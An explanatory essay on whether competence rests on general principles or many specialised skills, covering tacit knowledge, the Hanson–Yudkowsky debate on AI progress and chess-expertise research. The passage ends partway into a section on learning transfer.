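# Does human competence rest on general principles or on many specialised skills, and what follows for automation?

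## What does it mean for competence to rest on principles or on specialised skills?

Competence is the ability to do something well, such as framing a roof, reading an X-ray or keeping a company's accounts. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what it consists of. Some hold that competent people rely mainly on a few general abilities, or on one general way of learning, which they apply to any task. Others hold that they rely mainly on a very large stock of know-how, most of it useful for one kind of work and little else. The dispute is much older than computers, but it now matters in practice because the two views lead to different expectations about how quickly machines could take over human work.

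John Salvatier, who spent much of his teens helping his father work on the family's buildings, describes building a basement staircase in his 2017 essay *Reality Has a Surprising Amount of Detail*, later excerpted in Brettworks' *Resonant Thoughts* (2020). The staircase looks simple, with two long parallel boards, a row of shorter boards for the steps, and brackets to hold each step up. But the builder has to cut the ends of the long boards at the correct angle, and there is no obvious way to mark that angle on a sixteen-foot plank. A slope that looks reasonable during the cutting may not feel safe underfoot. The plank also turns out not to be straight, because lumber is cut wet and warps as it dries. Brackets lined up with their pencil marks twist as the screws tighten. Drilling guide holes first prevents this, but a builder who learns it too late has to move every bracket an inch or so,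 because a screw put back into an old hole follows the old path. Screws longer than two inches come out through the top of the step.

The trigonometry that relates the height of a staircase to its slope is a *general principle*, meaning a rule, concept or method that applies across many kinds of task. It also applies to roofs and land surveys. Knowing how to stop a stair bracket from twisting, which nobody could work out from geometry, is closer to a *specialised skill*, an ability that helps with one narrow kind of task. The line between the two is blurred. For example, knowing that lumber warps helps with building stairs, fences and floors, but not with welding.

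Salvatier accepts that principles can be useful. He recalls a long quarrel with his father over a set of garage stairs, in which he wanted to fetch his trigonometry textbook and calculate the angle, while his father insisted on tracing it. Looking back, he thinks he understood why the angle was hard to find, while his father understood that diagrams and calculations ignore the actual shape of the wood. He concludes that drawing a diagram was probably a good idea, but computing the angle from it probably wasn't. The disagreement is therefore about how much of a finished staircase comes from the diagram and how much from everything else.

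A *module* is a part of a mind or program that does one kind of job and works with other parts to complete a task. A carpenter might use one module to judge by eye whether a plank is straight and another to steady the saw. A module can serve many tasks (the same eye for straightness helps in hanging pictures), and the term applies whether evolution supplied the module or practice built it.

### Tacit knowledge

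Experienced builders seldom mention warped planks and guide holes. Salvatier explains that people stop seeing a detail once they have absorbed it, and then remember the task as having always been simple. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had already given the name *tacit knowledge* to know-how that a person uses reliably but cannot fully put into words. Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, "There are things that we know but cannot tell." The better-known version, "we can know more than we can tell", comes from the opening of his later book, *The Tacit Dimension*.

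Polanyi explains this by distinguishing two kinds of awareness. A cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on many small muscular acts to stay upright. She is aware of those acts only through what they achieve, and if she turned her full attention to them, she would no longer be able to ride. Recognising a face works the same way. The British police of his day kept a file of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness. The resulting picture was only one clue among others, though the witness might recognise the man himself at a glance. Similarly, medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook and still be unable to diagnose it until they have practised at the bedside.

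Polanyi accepts that researchers can sometimes find out how a skill works, for instance by studying a performer's movements. But he argues that the performer could do it before anyone found out, and that instructions always leave a gap which the pupil has to close by his own effort. Tacit knowledge is also different from specialised skill. The rule about two-inch screws is very narrow, yet it can be stated in a sentence. Polanyi thought that all understanding has a tacit side, including the understanding of ordinary words, which is among the most widely useful abilities. Tacit knowledge is a serious obstacle for programmers who want to write down the rules of a trade, but it need not be one for a machine that learns from examples and practice, as an apprentice does.

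### Three separate claims

People who are impressed by cases like the staircase tend to draw one or more of these conclusions, often without marking where one stops and the next begins:

1. What a competent adult draws on is mostly specific to the task at hand.
2. The method by which people learn is itself specialised, with (say) one way of learning faces and another way of learning language.
3. AI will need a separate advance for each area of work that it enters.

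Salvatier's stairs example illustrates only the claim about what adults know. Inferring the other two claims from that one means ignoring the difference between a *learning method*, the procedure by which a person or machine acquires skills, and *learned content*, the facts, patterns and skills that the method has stored.

The mathematician Alan Turing relied on that difference at the start of AI research. Turing (1950) wanted a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation, and guessed that it would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. He estimated that sixty people working at his pace of about a thousand digits of program a day could write that much in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested that programmers instead write a program that simulates a child's mind and then educate it. He compared the child's brain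 to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". The mechanism is the learning method, and education fills the sheets.

An adult's knowledge of a language is mostly specific to that language, even though the same way of learning works for all of them. A child who grows up in Lyon learns thousands of French words, the gender of every noun and many idioms, hardly any of which would help her in Osaka. But if her parents had moved to Osaka when she was a baby, she would have learned Japanese in the same way. Engineers who managed to copy her way of learning would therefore not need a separate invention for each language. The example doesn't show whether the same method would also teach her carpentry.

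The machine learning researcher Rich Sutton extends this combination of views to minds in general. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex". He argues that researchers should therefore stop building those contents into their programs and build in only the methods that can discover them. Someone who holds this view can accept all the detail Salvatier describes and still expect a single line of research to make AI competent in carpentry, medicine and law.

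It is easy to confuse a general ability to learn with the skills it produces, because in people the two always occur together. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) illustrates this with chess. Nobody is born knowing the game, so anyone who plays it well must have learned it, and we can fairly infer that they can learn other things too. We can't infer the same about a chess program, because its skill may come entirely from the ingenuity of its programmers.

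### The two positions

John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, put the case for specialisation in its strongest form in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015). He argues that any program that makes its owner intelligent about one thing makes it stupid about others. The world contains vastly more structure than a brain can hold, so evolution selected small tricks that yield large gains in inference. These tricks can be small only because they discard nearly all the information. A mind becomes more intelligent by adding different kinds of programs, such as those for spatial relations, emotional expressions and contagion. It must then settle which program to trust in each situation and translate between programs that store information in different formats. Tooby concludes that there is no master algorithm, and that adding more neurons or transistors will not produce general intelligence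 by itself. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, also pictured the mind as a large collection of special-purpose programs. The economist Robin Hanson, whose argument comes in the next section, takes a related view even of insects, attributing their intelligence largely to doing many small things robustly (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*).

The opposing position comes in two versions. In the first, a few general abilities, such as reasoning and planning, account for most adult competence, and a capable person can learn details like the guide holes in an afternoon. The second, set out in the essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, is about learning. Its hypothesis is that people are born with the machinery of learning and reward, a rough initial layout of the brain and a small library of simple circuits, and that they learn every other significant mental procedure. On this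 view, experience creates the specialised modules found in the adult brain. One argument for it is that the genome can hold only a limited amount of information, each extra piece of innate design uses some of that capacity, and evolution finds short designs far more easily than long ones. The essay concedes that these considerations are hard to quantify, and that innate skills would be a great advantage wherever they were useful often enough.

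These positions are partly compatible. Someone who believes in universal learning can agree with Tooby that an adult mind contains many narrow programs, while disagreeing about their origin. Someone who believes in a few general abilities has to reject even the claim that narrow programs account for most of human competence. Both sides also draw conclusions about machines from claims about brains, and that inference needs its own defence. Tooby remarks that evolution has tried only a tiny part of all possible programs, and he expects the rest to include many more specialised ones. But if evolution has tried so few, the design of the human brain is weak evidence about what engineers could find elsewhere. Equally, people might well learn by one general method that engineers fail to reproduce, in which case AI would still advance one area at a time. Chollet thinks the collection of special-purpose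 programs and the blank slate are both probably wrong as descriptions of human intelligence, and notes that many views lie between them.

### Some terms from AI

Most current AI systems are *neural networks*, programs made up of many simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit influences the next. In the most common kind of training, a procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, shifts each number slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Programmers write this learning method but not the final numbers, which hold the learned content, and they may have little idea how those numbers produce the result. A *large language model*, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network that has learned from huge quantities of text by predicting what comes next.

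*Reinforcement learning* is training in which a system tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that score well. Turing described the core idea in 1950, when he proposed that a reward signal should make the events that led up to it more likely to happen again, and a punishment signal should make them less likely. He also pointed out that if the teacher can use only rewards and punishments, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of signals sent. His example was a child who has to learn a poem by guessing and receives a blow for every wrong guess, which would mean a great many blows. He therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in some language as well.

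A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI systems. Benchmarks are cheap to run and treat every system alike, which is why they have driven so much AI research. Chollet warns that people who optimise for a single score tend to take shortcuts on whatever the score doesn't measure. On Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website, for example, winning programs are often so specialised to the contest that nobody can use them on the real problem behind it.

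### Why the answer matters for automation

Suppose that a company has built a machine that can make stairs, even from warped planks, and now wants one that can lay roofs. The extra expense of making an existing AI system good enough at one more task or job is its *adaptation cost*, and the two positions imply different adaptation costs. If each trade needs its own advance, the company must pay for new research each time, and automation spreads slowly from job to job. If the stair-building machine learns as an apprentice does, the company has already paid for the hard part. A roof still involves hundreds of details, but the machine can learn them from practice, and the company can then copy what one machine has learned to all the others. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* describes the extreme case, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI smart enough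 to do the work that humans can do at a competitive cost, so that one could hand it a task as one would hand it to a skilled employee.

The claim about what adults know is therefore not enough to determine what follows for automation. It bears on how much there is to learn for each job, but the effort needed to learn it depends on the method. With a good enough method, even a large amount takes little effort to learn.

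In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) turns this into a challenge to the AI companies. He says they were training skills into their models piece by piece, with a whole supply chain of firms building reinforcement learning exercises to teach a model to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He argues that if the models will soon learn on the job by themselves, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent. This is a good test for anyone who expects both fast progress and a long list of hand-prepared exercises, but it overlooks the possibility that practice on many separate skills gradually makes the next one easier to learn. Psychologists call this effect *transfer*, meaning improvement on one task caused by training on another. If transfer is strong, adapting a model to a new job could take a lot of training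 at first but less with each job, and a company that began by teaching its models one skill at a time might not have to go on doing so.

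## Why do some people hold that competence is mostly a large collection of specific skills?

The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, has defended the specialised view since at least 2008. He developed his argument in reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then also wrote for Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI system might improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event known as "foom". The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up related ideas in his book *Superintelligence*, and Hanson answered in a 2014 blog post, *I Still Don't Get Foom*. He found it plausible that machines would eventually beat people at almost every mental task, but he couldn't see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go within weeks from losing to a single person to taking over the world.

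His reasons are mostly claims about what intelligence consists of, so they also bear on whether one discovery could make AI competent at many jobs.

### Many tasks and many modules

Hanson defines intelligence as the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many of them, so a machine becomes more intelligent by getting better at tasks, much as a school's average mark rises when its pupils' marks rise. He concludes that there is no one place to improve intelligence. The definition alone doesn't support that conclusion, since a single change, such as a better head teacher, might raise every pupil's mark. Hanson's conclusion also relies on his claim that most mental tasks require many modules, which he thinks explains why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. If he is right, a system that performs well across a wide range of tasks would probably need thousands of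 good modules, and a much better system would need better versions of all of them.

Hanson's main comparison is to software. Code that works in one setting often fails in a slightly different one. Programmers try to avoid this by writing more abstract code, but Hanson thinks this is usually hard, so they spend much of their time writing new modules that closely resemble old ones.

Hanson also thinks that the quality of the modules matters much more than the architecture, the overall design that connects them. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that research papers of his day usually included a box diagram of the system's architecture, but that the good systems were good because somebody had done a lot of work to make the whole thing run. He suggested that researchers vary both the architecture and the effort spent on filling it in, and measure how much each contributes. His view would survive if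 a better architecture improved performance by 10%, but if it improved performance by a factor of 100, one team could suddenly get far ahead of all the others. Hanson cited no such study, so this premise rests largely on his own experience, which ended in the early 1990s.

Hanson accepts that human abilities are unusually general. In Overcoming Bias' *General Evolvable Brains*, he explains this by comparing the brain to a single-celled organism. A cell has to make its materials from whatever is around it, using enzymes that each promote particular chemical reactions. Some cells cope with a wider range of surroundings than others, mainly because they keep more kinds of enzymes, including many they don't currently need. Keeping the extra enzymes takes resources, but it makes it easier for evolution to find useful new combinations. Hanson illustrates this with a circuit that has four inputs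 and four outputs. By his account, four logic gates are enough to produce every possible relation between inputs and outputs, but random changes easily lead to new relations only if the circuit has many more gates than it needs, and sixteen are enough.

A brain designed along the same lines would have far more mental tools than any one task needs, and some simple ways to search for combinations that work. The search is general, so even Hanson's picture includes a general component. He gives it a small role but doesn't measure how much it contributes compared with the tools.

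### Where the value of tools lies

Hanson expects most of the value of intelligence to lie in a great many specific tools, because he thinks this is true of so many other things. In the AI Impacts interview, his examples are what people learn in school and on the job, what companies know, and the advantages that some nations have over others. In each case, he says, relatively little of the value lies in the most general tools. He says the values follow a power law but gives no exponent.

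In a power law of this kind, a tool's value is proportional to 1/r^s, where r is its rank from most to least valuable and s is a fixed power. The share of the total value held by the top tools depends heavily on s. In an invented example, which is not Hanson's, a worker has 100,000 tools. The top ten's share is the sum of 1/r^s over the first ten ranks, divided by the same sum over all 100,000.

| Exponent s | Share of total value in the top ten tools | Number of top tools that together hold half the value |
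|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | about 25,000 |
| 1 | 24% | 237 |
| 2 | 94% | 1 |

Each row describes a worker with a few valuable tools and a very large number of minor ones. With an exponent of 0.5, Hanson is clearly right, and a discovery that supplied the ten best tools would hardly matter. With an exponent of 2, the best tool alone accounts for 61% of the value, so whoever found it would have most of what makes the worker competent. His conclusion therefore depends on the exponent, which somebody would have to measure. His observations about schools and firms suggest that he thinks the exponent is low, but they don't establish that it is.

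Knowing the exponent wouldn't fully settle the question, because a ranking by value doesn't measure how general each tool is, and the most valuable tool might be a narrow one. Adding up the values also assumes that each tool is worth the same whatever else the worker has. That isn't true of reading, for example, because a clerk who can't read can't use most of her other skills.

The choice of measure matters a lot, as Hanson shows with an example he gives for another purpose. In a program of 100,000 lines, he says, 100 lines might account for 90% of the running time. If we measure importance by running time, nearly all of it is in those 100 lines, yet the program won't work without the rest. Hanson uses the example to warn neuroscientists that they might understand a simple process that fills 90% of the brain's volume and still know very little about how the brain does what it does.

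Hanson also points to other fields where general theories have proved limited. In *Irreducible Detail*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that there are so many possible codes, and so many ways to look for weaknesses in them, that one method is unlikely to break them all. Codebreakers therefore rely on knowing many specific things. Similarly, an ability to predict the returns on particular investments would be so valuable that few people can often have it. He thinks the same is true of intelligence, which has some useful general theory and a vast amount of detail that no theory will compress.

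A reader commented beneath the post that the list mixes two kinds of system, those with a fixed limit on prediction and those that change in response to any new theory. Markets and codes are the second kind, because traders use up a pattern by trading on it and codemakers avoid codes that people know how to break. Lumber and lung tissue don't change in response to what carpenters and radiologists learn, so markets and codes are weak evidence about how far general methods could go in carpentry and radiology.

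### Does progress come in small steps?

*Lumpiness* is the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. Hanson expects progress in AI to be about as lumpy as progress elsewhere, which he thinks is not very lumpy. One of his examples is the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, where the biggest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. Big ideas also usually need many small ones to make them work, which spreads their effect over time.

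Hanson partly derives this premise from his claim about tools. If a typical innovation improves one tool by some percentage, and most of the value lies in minor tools, then most of the gains will come from improving minor tools. The reasoning is sound, but if the claim about tools is wrong, this premise loses that support. In the invented example, making the best tool 10% more valuable would raise the total by about 6% with an exponent of 2, and by less than 0.02% with an exponent of 0.5.

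Hanson looks for more direct evidence in citations, assuming that bigger advances attract more of them. A post on Overcoming Bias quotes a paper from *Science* in which researchers divided each paper's citation count by the average for its discipline and year, and found that most disciplines then follow the same curve. Hanson argues that if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations would be distributed unusually unequally. He predicted that recent machine learning would look much like other fields, but he did not run the test.

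The test may also be a poor one. Hanson notes that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would show the same curve however lumpy its progress. He considers this unlikely, but the *Science* paper describes a model in which papers attract citations partly because they already have many. This could produce similar curves in every field, whether or not the discoveries behind them differ in size.

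Even if research advances in small steps, what machines can do may change suddenly. A reader of the citations post gave the example of the first atomic bomb, where many improvements each added nothing to the yield on their own but together took it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. Similarly, in *General Evolvable Brains* Hanson expects machines to improve gradually as researchers collect more tools, except when somebody finds an unusually big tool or when there are finally enough tools to do some important job. Employers could therefore automate a particular job quite quickly even if modules accumulate slowly.

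### Culture and the ape brain

The origin of humans looks like a counterexample to all this, because one species became able to do an enormous range of new things quickly by evolutionary standards. Hanson answers that people outdid the other apes through culture. He told AI Impacts that he defers to the research on this subject. As he reads it, a person without culture isn't much more capable than a chimpanzee, and the two species' brains have much the same architecture. The difference is that humans became able to accumulate innovations. This took only modest improvements in a few abilities, such as watching others, mapping their movements onto one's own body, controlling fine movements and making distinct sounds. Once these abilities passed a threshold, people could copy their neighbours' discoveries and add to them. On this account, a builder who knows about guide holes is mostly using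 other people's discoveries.

The podcaster Liron Shapira debated Hanson in July 2024 and then published edited excerpts with his own commentary as *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (Shapira, 2024). Shapira objects that an ape that copied physicists very well would still not invent the theory of relativity. He thinks culture consists of brains passing notes to each other, and that each idea still needs a brain able to understand it. He also points out that human heads grew until they could barely fit through the mother's pelvis, and that many babies died in childbirth as a result. He argues that larger brains must have brought large benefits for natural selection to favour them despite these deaths. Hanson agreed that bigger brains were valuable, but he said a brain a quarter of the size might have been able to support culture. He also doubted that a bigger brain was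 among the most promising ways to improve on people.

Another objection is that Hanson's history supports the opposite conclusion. The ability to absorb culture is a small set of skills, yet almost everything that people now do depends on it. If a few shared abilities can be needed for nearly all tasks, then we can infer little about how many discoveries AI needs from the number of specific skills a competent adult has. Hanson concedes much of the history behind this objection. He told AI Impacts that many independent changes are unlikely to have happened at once, and that one was probably the most important. In *AI Risk, Again* (Overcoming Bias, March 2023), he grants that the human, farming and industrial revolutions each probably resulted, in a sense, from a single innovation.

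He replies that these were the three biggest innovations in human history, and that large parts of the world grew together each time. He also thinks that whatever happened early in human history made abilities grow faster but did not immediately make anyone much more capable. In the debate with Shapira, he said that early humans grew faster than before but still took about a quarter of a million years to double.

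But the first people who could absorb culture had very little of it to absorb, and their descendants had to invent the rest. A machine with the same ability could draw on thousands of years of written discoveries, though not on the tacit knowledge behind them. So the slow start of human culture is weak evidence that such an ability would be slow to produce results in AI.

### Yudkowsky's case for a few deep factors

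Hanson thinks many clever people disagree with him because academics look for the simple essence of a subject and tend to picture intelligence as whatever the best academics have. They look at a mathematician like John von Neumann and assume that he must have been better than others at about five core things, because he couldn't have been better at 100,000. Hanson thinks that anyone who studied competition between firms or between species would find it natural to believe that von Neumann was better at 100,000 things. This may explain why people like the idea of a simple essence, but it has no bearing on whether the idea is true.

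*Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, an essay that grew out of a live debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson in June 2011, includes one of Yudkowsky's arguments for the opposing view, that competence rests mostly on general intelligence. He argued that humans split from the other primates too recently for evolution to have made more than a few complex changes to the brain. Chimpanzees aren't particularly adapted to mathematics, so he concluded that the human ability to do it must come from some general intelligence that applies to all kinds of tasks, which he called "the master trick", and perhaps a few specific adaptations.

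Hanson's account of culture also fits the short time available. If the common ancestor already had most of the modules, evolution needed to improve only the few that copying depends on, and people could invent mathematics later. The short time is evidence against many new innate modules, but it doesn't favour the master trick over culture.

The two sides also disagree about what drives improvement over the long run. Shapira described to Hanson a three-level scheme from the 2008 debate. The top level contains the dominant processes of improvement, such as natural selection and human brains. The middle level contains improvements to those processes, such as sex, writing and science, and the bottom level contains particular inventions, such as the light bulb. Shapira puts culture on the middle level, as a support that brains built for themselves. Hanson sees no reason to rank it below evolution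 by DNA. A better algorithm for thinking would speed up everything that depends on thinking if brains matter most, but it would be just one of many useful innovations if collecting and spreading innovations matters most.

Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero as strong evidence against the idea that AI must advance slowly because it has to duplicate all the work of human civilisation. The program learned the board game Go without using any of the knowledge that people had built up about it, and then played better than earlier programs that had used that knowledge. Hanson replied, in the post on citations, that one large advance shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how large advances usually are, just as one large earthquake shouldn't change our estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. Hanson also told AI Impacts about an analysis of an earlier program, AlphaGo,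 which found that its success was ahead of the trend over time but in line with the trend after allowing for the computing power used.

These replies concern the size of the advance. Yudkowsky's example also shows that a general procedure made a large body of human know-how unnecessary, at least in one game with fixed rules. This is evidence about the learning method, but it doesn't show that playing Go well is simple, because the trained program may have stored a lot of detail of its own.

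Yudkowsky also complained that nothing short of the end of the world seemed able to disprove Hanson's theory. Hanson has since named several findings that would count against it. Besides a second large advance and unusually lumpy citations, they include an architecture that greatly outperforms its rivals and an important architectural difference between the brains of humans and other primates.

### One way of learning or hundreds?

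Hanson writes that evolution filled the human brain with well-honed modules, a view close to Tooby's. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* proposes instead that experience creates the modules through one general learning system. If that is right, the brain could still have as many modules as Hanson thinks, but engineers would need to copy only the system that makes them.

Some of Hanson's evidence for his toolbox fits this alternative just as well. He notes that people use smaller volumes of the brain as they get better at a task, that they often recover abilities after brain damage, and that even losing half a brain may not greatly reduce performance. He supposes that the brain recovers by finding other combinations of its remaining tools, but a general learning system would also recover if it could retrain spare tissue.

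In *I Still Don't Get Foom*, he answers the objection by saying that learning is itself specialised. To become much better at learning, a project would have to improve at hundreds of specific kinds of learning, which he thinks is very hard for a small project. He also doubts that there is much useful new theory to find about the basic nature of intelligence. His conclusion depends most on the claim that learning is specialised, yet he gives less evidence for it than for almost anything else in the argument.

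### Hanson's view since the arrival of language models

Judging by his statements in 2023 and 2024, large language models did not change Hanson's mind. In *AI Risk, Again* he points out that roughly every thirty years since the 1930s, impressive demonstrations have led many people to fear that machines would soon take over all human labour, and each time they were wrong. He recalls in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that he made a similar mistake in 1983, when he read about new AI systems, decided that machines must be close to outthinking people, and left his physics degree for Silicon Valley. He says there that our minds feel simple to us but contain far more complexity than we can see by looking inward.

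In the same piece, written when the language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave about 2150 as his median date for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it wouldn't come within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. He also thought that emulations, computer copies of individual human brains, were slightly more likely to reach human level first than systems based on language models. In the 2024 debate he said it was "not at all crazy" to expect that people would still do some jobs better than AI in 2100.

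Hanson needs more than the module argument to reach these dates. He also relies on what AI researchers say about progress in their own specialities, and above all on how income is divided. Far more income goes to human workers than to machines, far more to machines than to computers, and far more to computers than to AI. He says that AI's share has long been very low and has risen very slowly. Shapira objects that this measure would give warning too late, and prefers to track how many areas AI systems have entered and how well they perform in each. That objection is serious for someone who fears a sudden catastrophe, but income is still a fairly direct measure of how much work machines have taken over, although it may lag well behind what they can do.

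Hanson added a note to *AI Risk, Again* about the claim that models trained only to predict the next piece of text will match or surpass people, given enough data and hardware. He answers that this wouldn't be enough for a foom, or intelligence explosion, because the system would also need to be very good at designing and testing new architectures. This responds to Yudkowsky's prediction of a foom but leaves open whether one way of training could produce competence in most occupations without one.

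## What do studies of human experts and learners show?

Robin Hanson expects most of a person's competence to come from a great many specific tools, but he doesn't count how many any particular expert has. Psychologists have come closest to such a count with chess players, who have official ratings and often leave an exact record of their games.

### What chess masters remember

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot set the direction of this research in the 1940s. He compared how chess masters and weaker players chose their moves, and found no large difference in how many moves they considered or how far ahead they looked, as Chase and Simon (1973) recount in *Perception in Chess*. The masters were better at thinking of good moves to consider. The difference in memory was much clearer. After looking for five seconds at a position from a game they didn't know, the masters could put 23 or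 24 of its 25 pieces back on an empty board. Simon (1973) reports that good amateurs replaced only about half of the pieces, and novices about eight.

According to Simon, everyone from chess master to novice replaced only three or four pieces when the pieces had been scattered over the board at random. An exceptional memory should have helped with these positions too, so masters seem to remember real positions well because they have seen many of the parts before.

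William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with three players: a master, a good amateur and a beginner. After a first look at middle-game positions with 24 to 26 pieces, the master correctly replaced about 16 pieces, the amateur eight and the beginner four. On random boards the master had no advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master scored well below de Groot's masters, and he complained that some of the positions looked unreasonable or came from the middle of an exchange of pieces. On nine calmer positions he replaced 81% of the pieces, against 49% for the amateur and 33% for the beginner. He recognised four of the nine, but this hardly affected his score.

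Chase and Simon also wanted to know what the familiar parts were. They asked the players to copy a position that stayed in view, and filmed them to see when they glanced back at it. Pieces placed after one glance usually followed each other within two seconds. Chase and Simon therefore treated any run of pieces with gaps of less than two seconds, in either task, as one remembered unit, or *chunk*. Pieces in the same chunk tended to stand next to each other, defend each other or share a colour. Pieces separated by a longer pause were related in these ways about as often as chance would predict. The first chunk that the master recalled from a middle-game position contained 3.8 pieces on average, compared with 2.4 for the beginner.

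Later work has slightly weakened the finding about random boards. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, Gobet and Simon tested 20 players with viewing times from one second to a minute. They fitted curves to the results, which put recall of a real position after one second at about 71% for masters and about 25% for good amateurs. For random positions, the figures were 19% and 9%. Gobet and Simon explain the masters' advantage on random positions by noting that small familiar patterns sometimes occur by chance, and that a player who knows more patterns will notice more of them.

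### How many patterns does a master know?

In *Chunks*, Gobet explains how Simon and his colleague Kevin Gilmartin estimated the number of patterns a chess master knows. They used computer simulations and mathematical extrapolation, which gave a range of 10,000 to 100,000. People usually quote 50,000, which is roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows.

Gobet and Simon later used a program called CHREST, which scans several thousand positions from masters' games and stores the groups of pieces it finds, known as chunks. They then showed it new positions and counted how many pieces it could put back. They chose the number of stored chunks so that the program's recall after seeing a position for five seconds roughly matched that of a given class of player. In *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, the match required 500 chunks for good amateurs, 10,000 for experts (the grade below master)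 and 300,000 for masters.

The researchers chose these numbers to fit the scores at five seconds, so those scores can't also test the theory. On the whole, the same three stores also reproduce what players do at other viewing times, which is a better test. But the estimate for masters is very sensitive to small errors. The program recalled about 8% less than human masters at five seconds. By the fitted curves, going from 10,000 to 300,000 chunks raised its recall at that viewing time by about 29 percentage points, so closing the gap by adding chunks alone would take more than double the 300,000. Gobet and Simon acknowledge that they have no strong independent evidence of how many chunks masters hold.

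The count also depends on what we treat as one pattern. More than three quarters of the chunks that Chase and Simon's master recalled belonged to three familiar types: chains of pawns, the usual arrangements around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. The psychologist Dennis Holding argued that a player might store a pattern once and recognise it in either colour and anywhere on the board, which would make the total far smaller. This is a small version of the dispute about general principles. A player who stored the idea of a bishop attacking a protected knight could use it in many positions, without needing a new entry for each set of exact squares.

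Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested Holding's suggestion by showing 25 players mirror images of real positions, which keep the relations between the pieces but move them to other squares. Swapping the two players' sides of the board made no reliable difference, but swapping left and right reduced recall. Masters' recall fell from 77% of the pieces to 63%, and weaker players' scores also fell. The average loss was 10 percentage points, compared with 11 for a simple version of CHREST that stored only patterns on exact squares. Gobet and Simon concluded that chunks are mostly tied to particular squares, and they rejected Holding's lower count of chunks.

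The close match is good evidence that players store specific patterns. But Gobet and Simon compared two extreme theories, and they accept that players may also store some patterns in a more abstract form. They add that many different patterns may call for the same general response, such as an attack on the king. A memory test can't detect that kind of generality, because players only have to put the pieces back.

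### From patterns to moves

Some of what chess players store seems to be more flexible than a list of squares. Gobet and Simon suggest that chunks which recur often grow into *templates*, which combine a fixed core of about a dozen pieces with slots for details that vary. A player who recognises a common opening can fill in the slots quickly. When Gobet and Simon stopped CHREST from using the slots, its recall after ten seconds fell from 84% to 64.5%. A template still applies to one kind of chess position, but it covers many individual positions.

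Players also use rules of thumb. Gobet (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, gives an example: if a file (a column of the board) is open, a player should consider moving a rook onto it. The rule is easy to state, but to use it a player has to notice the open file and judge whether the resulting position is good. Gobet thinks both depend on recognising familiar patterns.

Looking ahead is an even more general method, since people also use it to plan journeys and building work. De Groot had found that masters did no more of it than weaker players, but he had mostly compared grandmasters with players who were already strong. Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, review later experiments that included weaker players, in which stronger players generally did search more, and much more in very complex positions. Chassy and Gobet conclude that experts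 rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when it is complex and they have time. Even then, they can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations, so they need patterns to choose which moves to examine. If patterns make search more effective in this way, a master's skill can't be divided into fixed shares for patterns and search.

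Some chess knowledge is so specific that it applies to a single situation. Chassy and Gobet estimated how many opening moves players memorise as part of known sequences. They used a commercial chess program to find where a player first left the catalogue of known openings in each of 76,562 games from 2008. They assumed that this player knew the sequence up to that point. To calculate a total from the length of one sequence, they also had to assume how many of the opponent's possible moves a player prepares for at each turn. The table gives the totals if that number is two or three, counting each side's moves separately.

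| Class of player | Average known moves before leaving the catalogue | Moves to learn, if preparing for two | Moves to learn, if preparing for three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (class B) | 14.3 | 889 | 10,930 |
| Good amateur (class A) | 15.6 | 2,297 | 32,800 |
| Candidate master | 16.7 | 2,553 | 59,044 |
| Master | 18.0 | 3,577 | 98,410 |

Chassy and Gobet prefer the last column, so they estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. The measured difference between an average player and a master is less than four moves, and nearly all of the rest of the estimate comes from the assumption about branching. As a rough check, they point to two strong masters who could recognise almost every position from the games they had played. This suggests that each remembered about 30,000 moves of his own games, so 100,000 is at least possible. They also note that much of this knowledge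 comes from decades of analysis by other people, which a player can learn without repeating it. That fits Hanson's view that culture supplies most of what a competent person knows.

They also describe an experiment that measured how much worse players do without such specialised knowledge. Players remembered positions and solved problems about one standard deviation better when the positions came from openings they had specialised in. A grandmaster outside her usual openings would therefore play like a master, but on the chess rating scale a master is still at least three and a half standard deviations above the average player. Most of a grandmaster's skill therefore carries over to openings she hasn't specialised in, although it may do so through thousands of other patterns.

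### Does training in one skill improve others?

If chess skill also carried over to schoolwork, that would be *far transfer*, which is improvement on a task quite unlike the one a person practised. *Near transfer* is improvement on a similar task. Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth began the experimental study of both in 1901. They trained people to estimate the areas of rectangles and found that the training helped much less when people judged other sizes and shapes. They proposed that practice on one task improves another only to the extent that the two share elements, which became known as the theory of identical elements.

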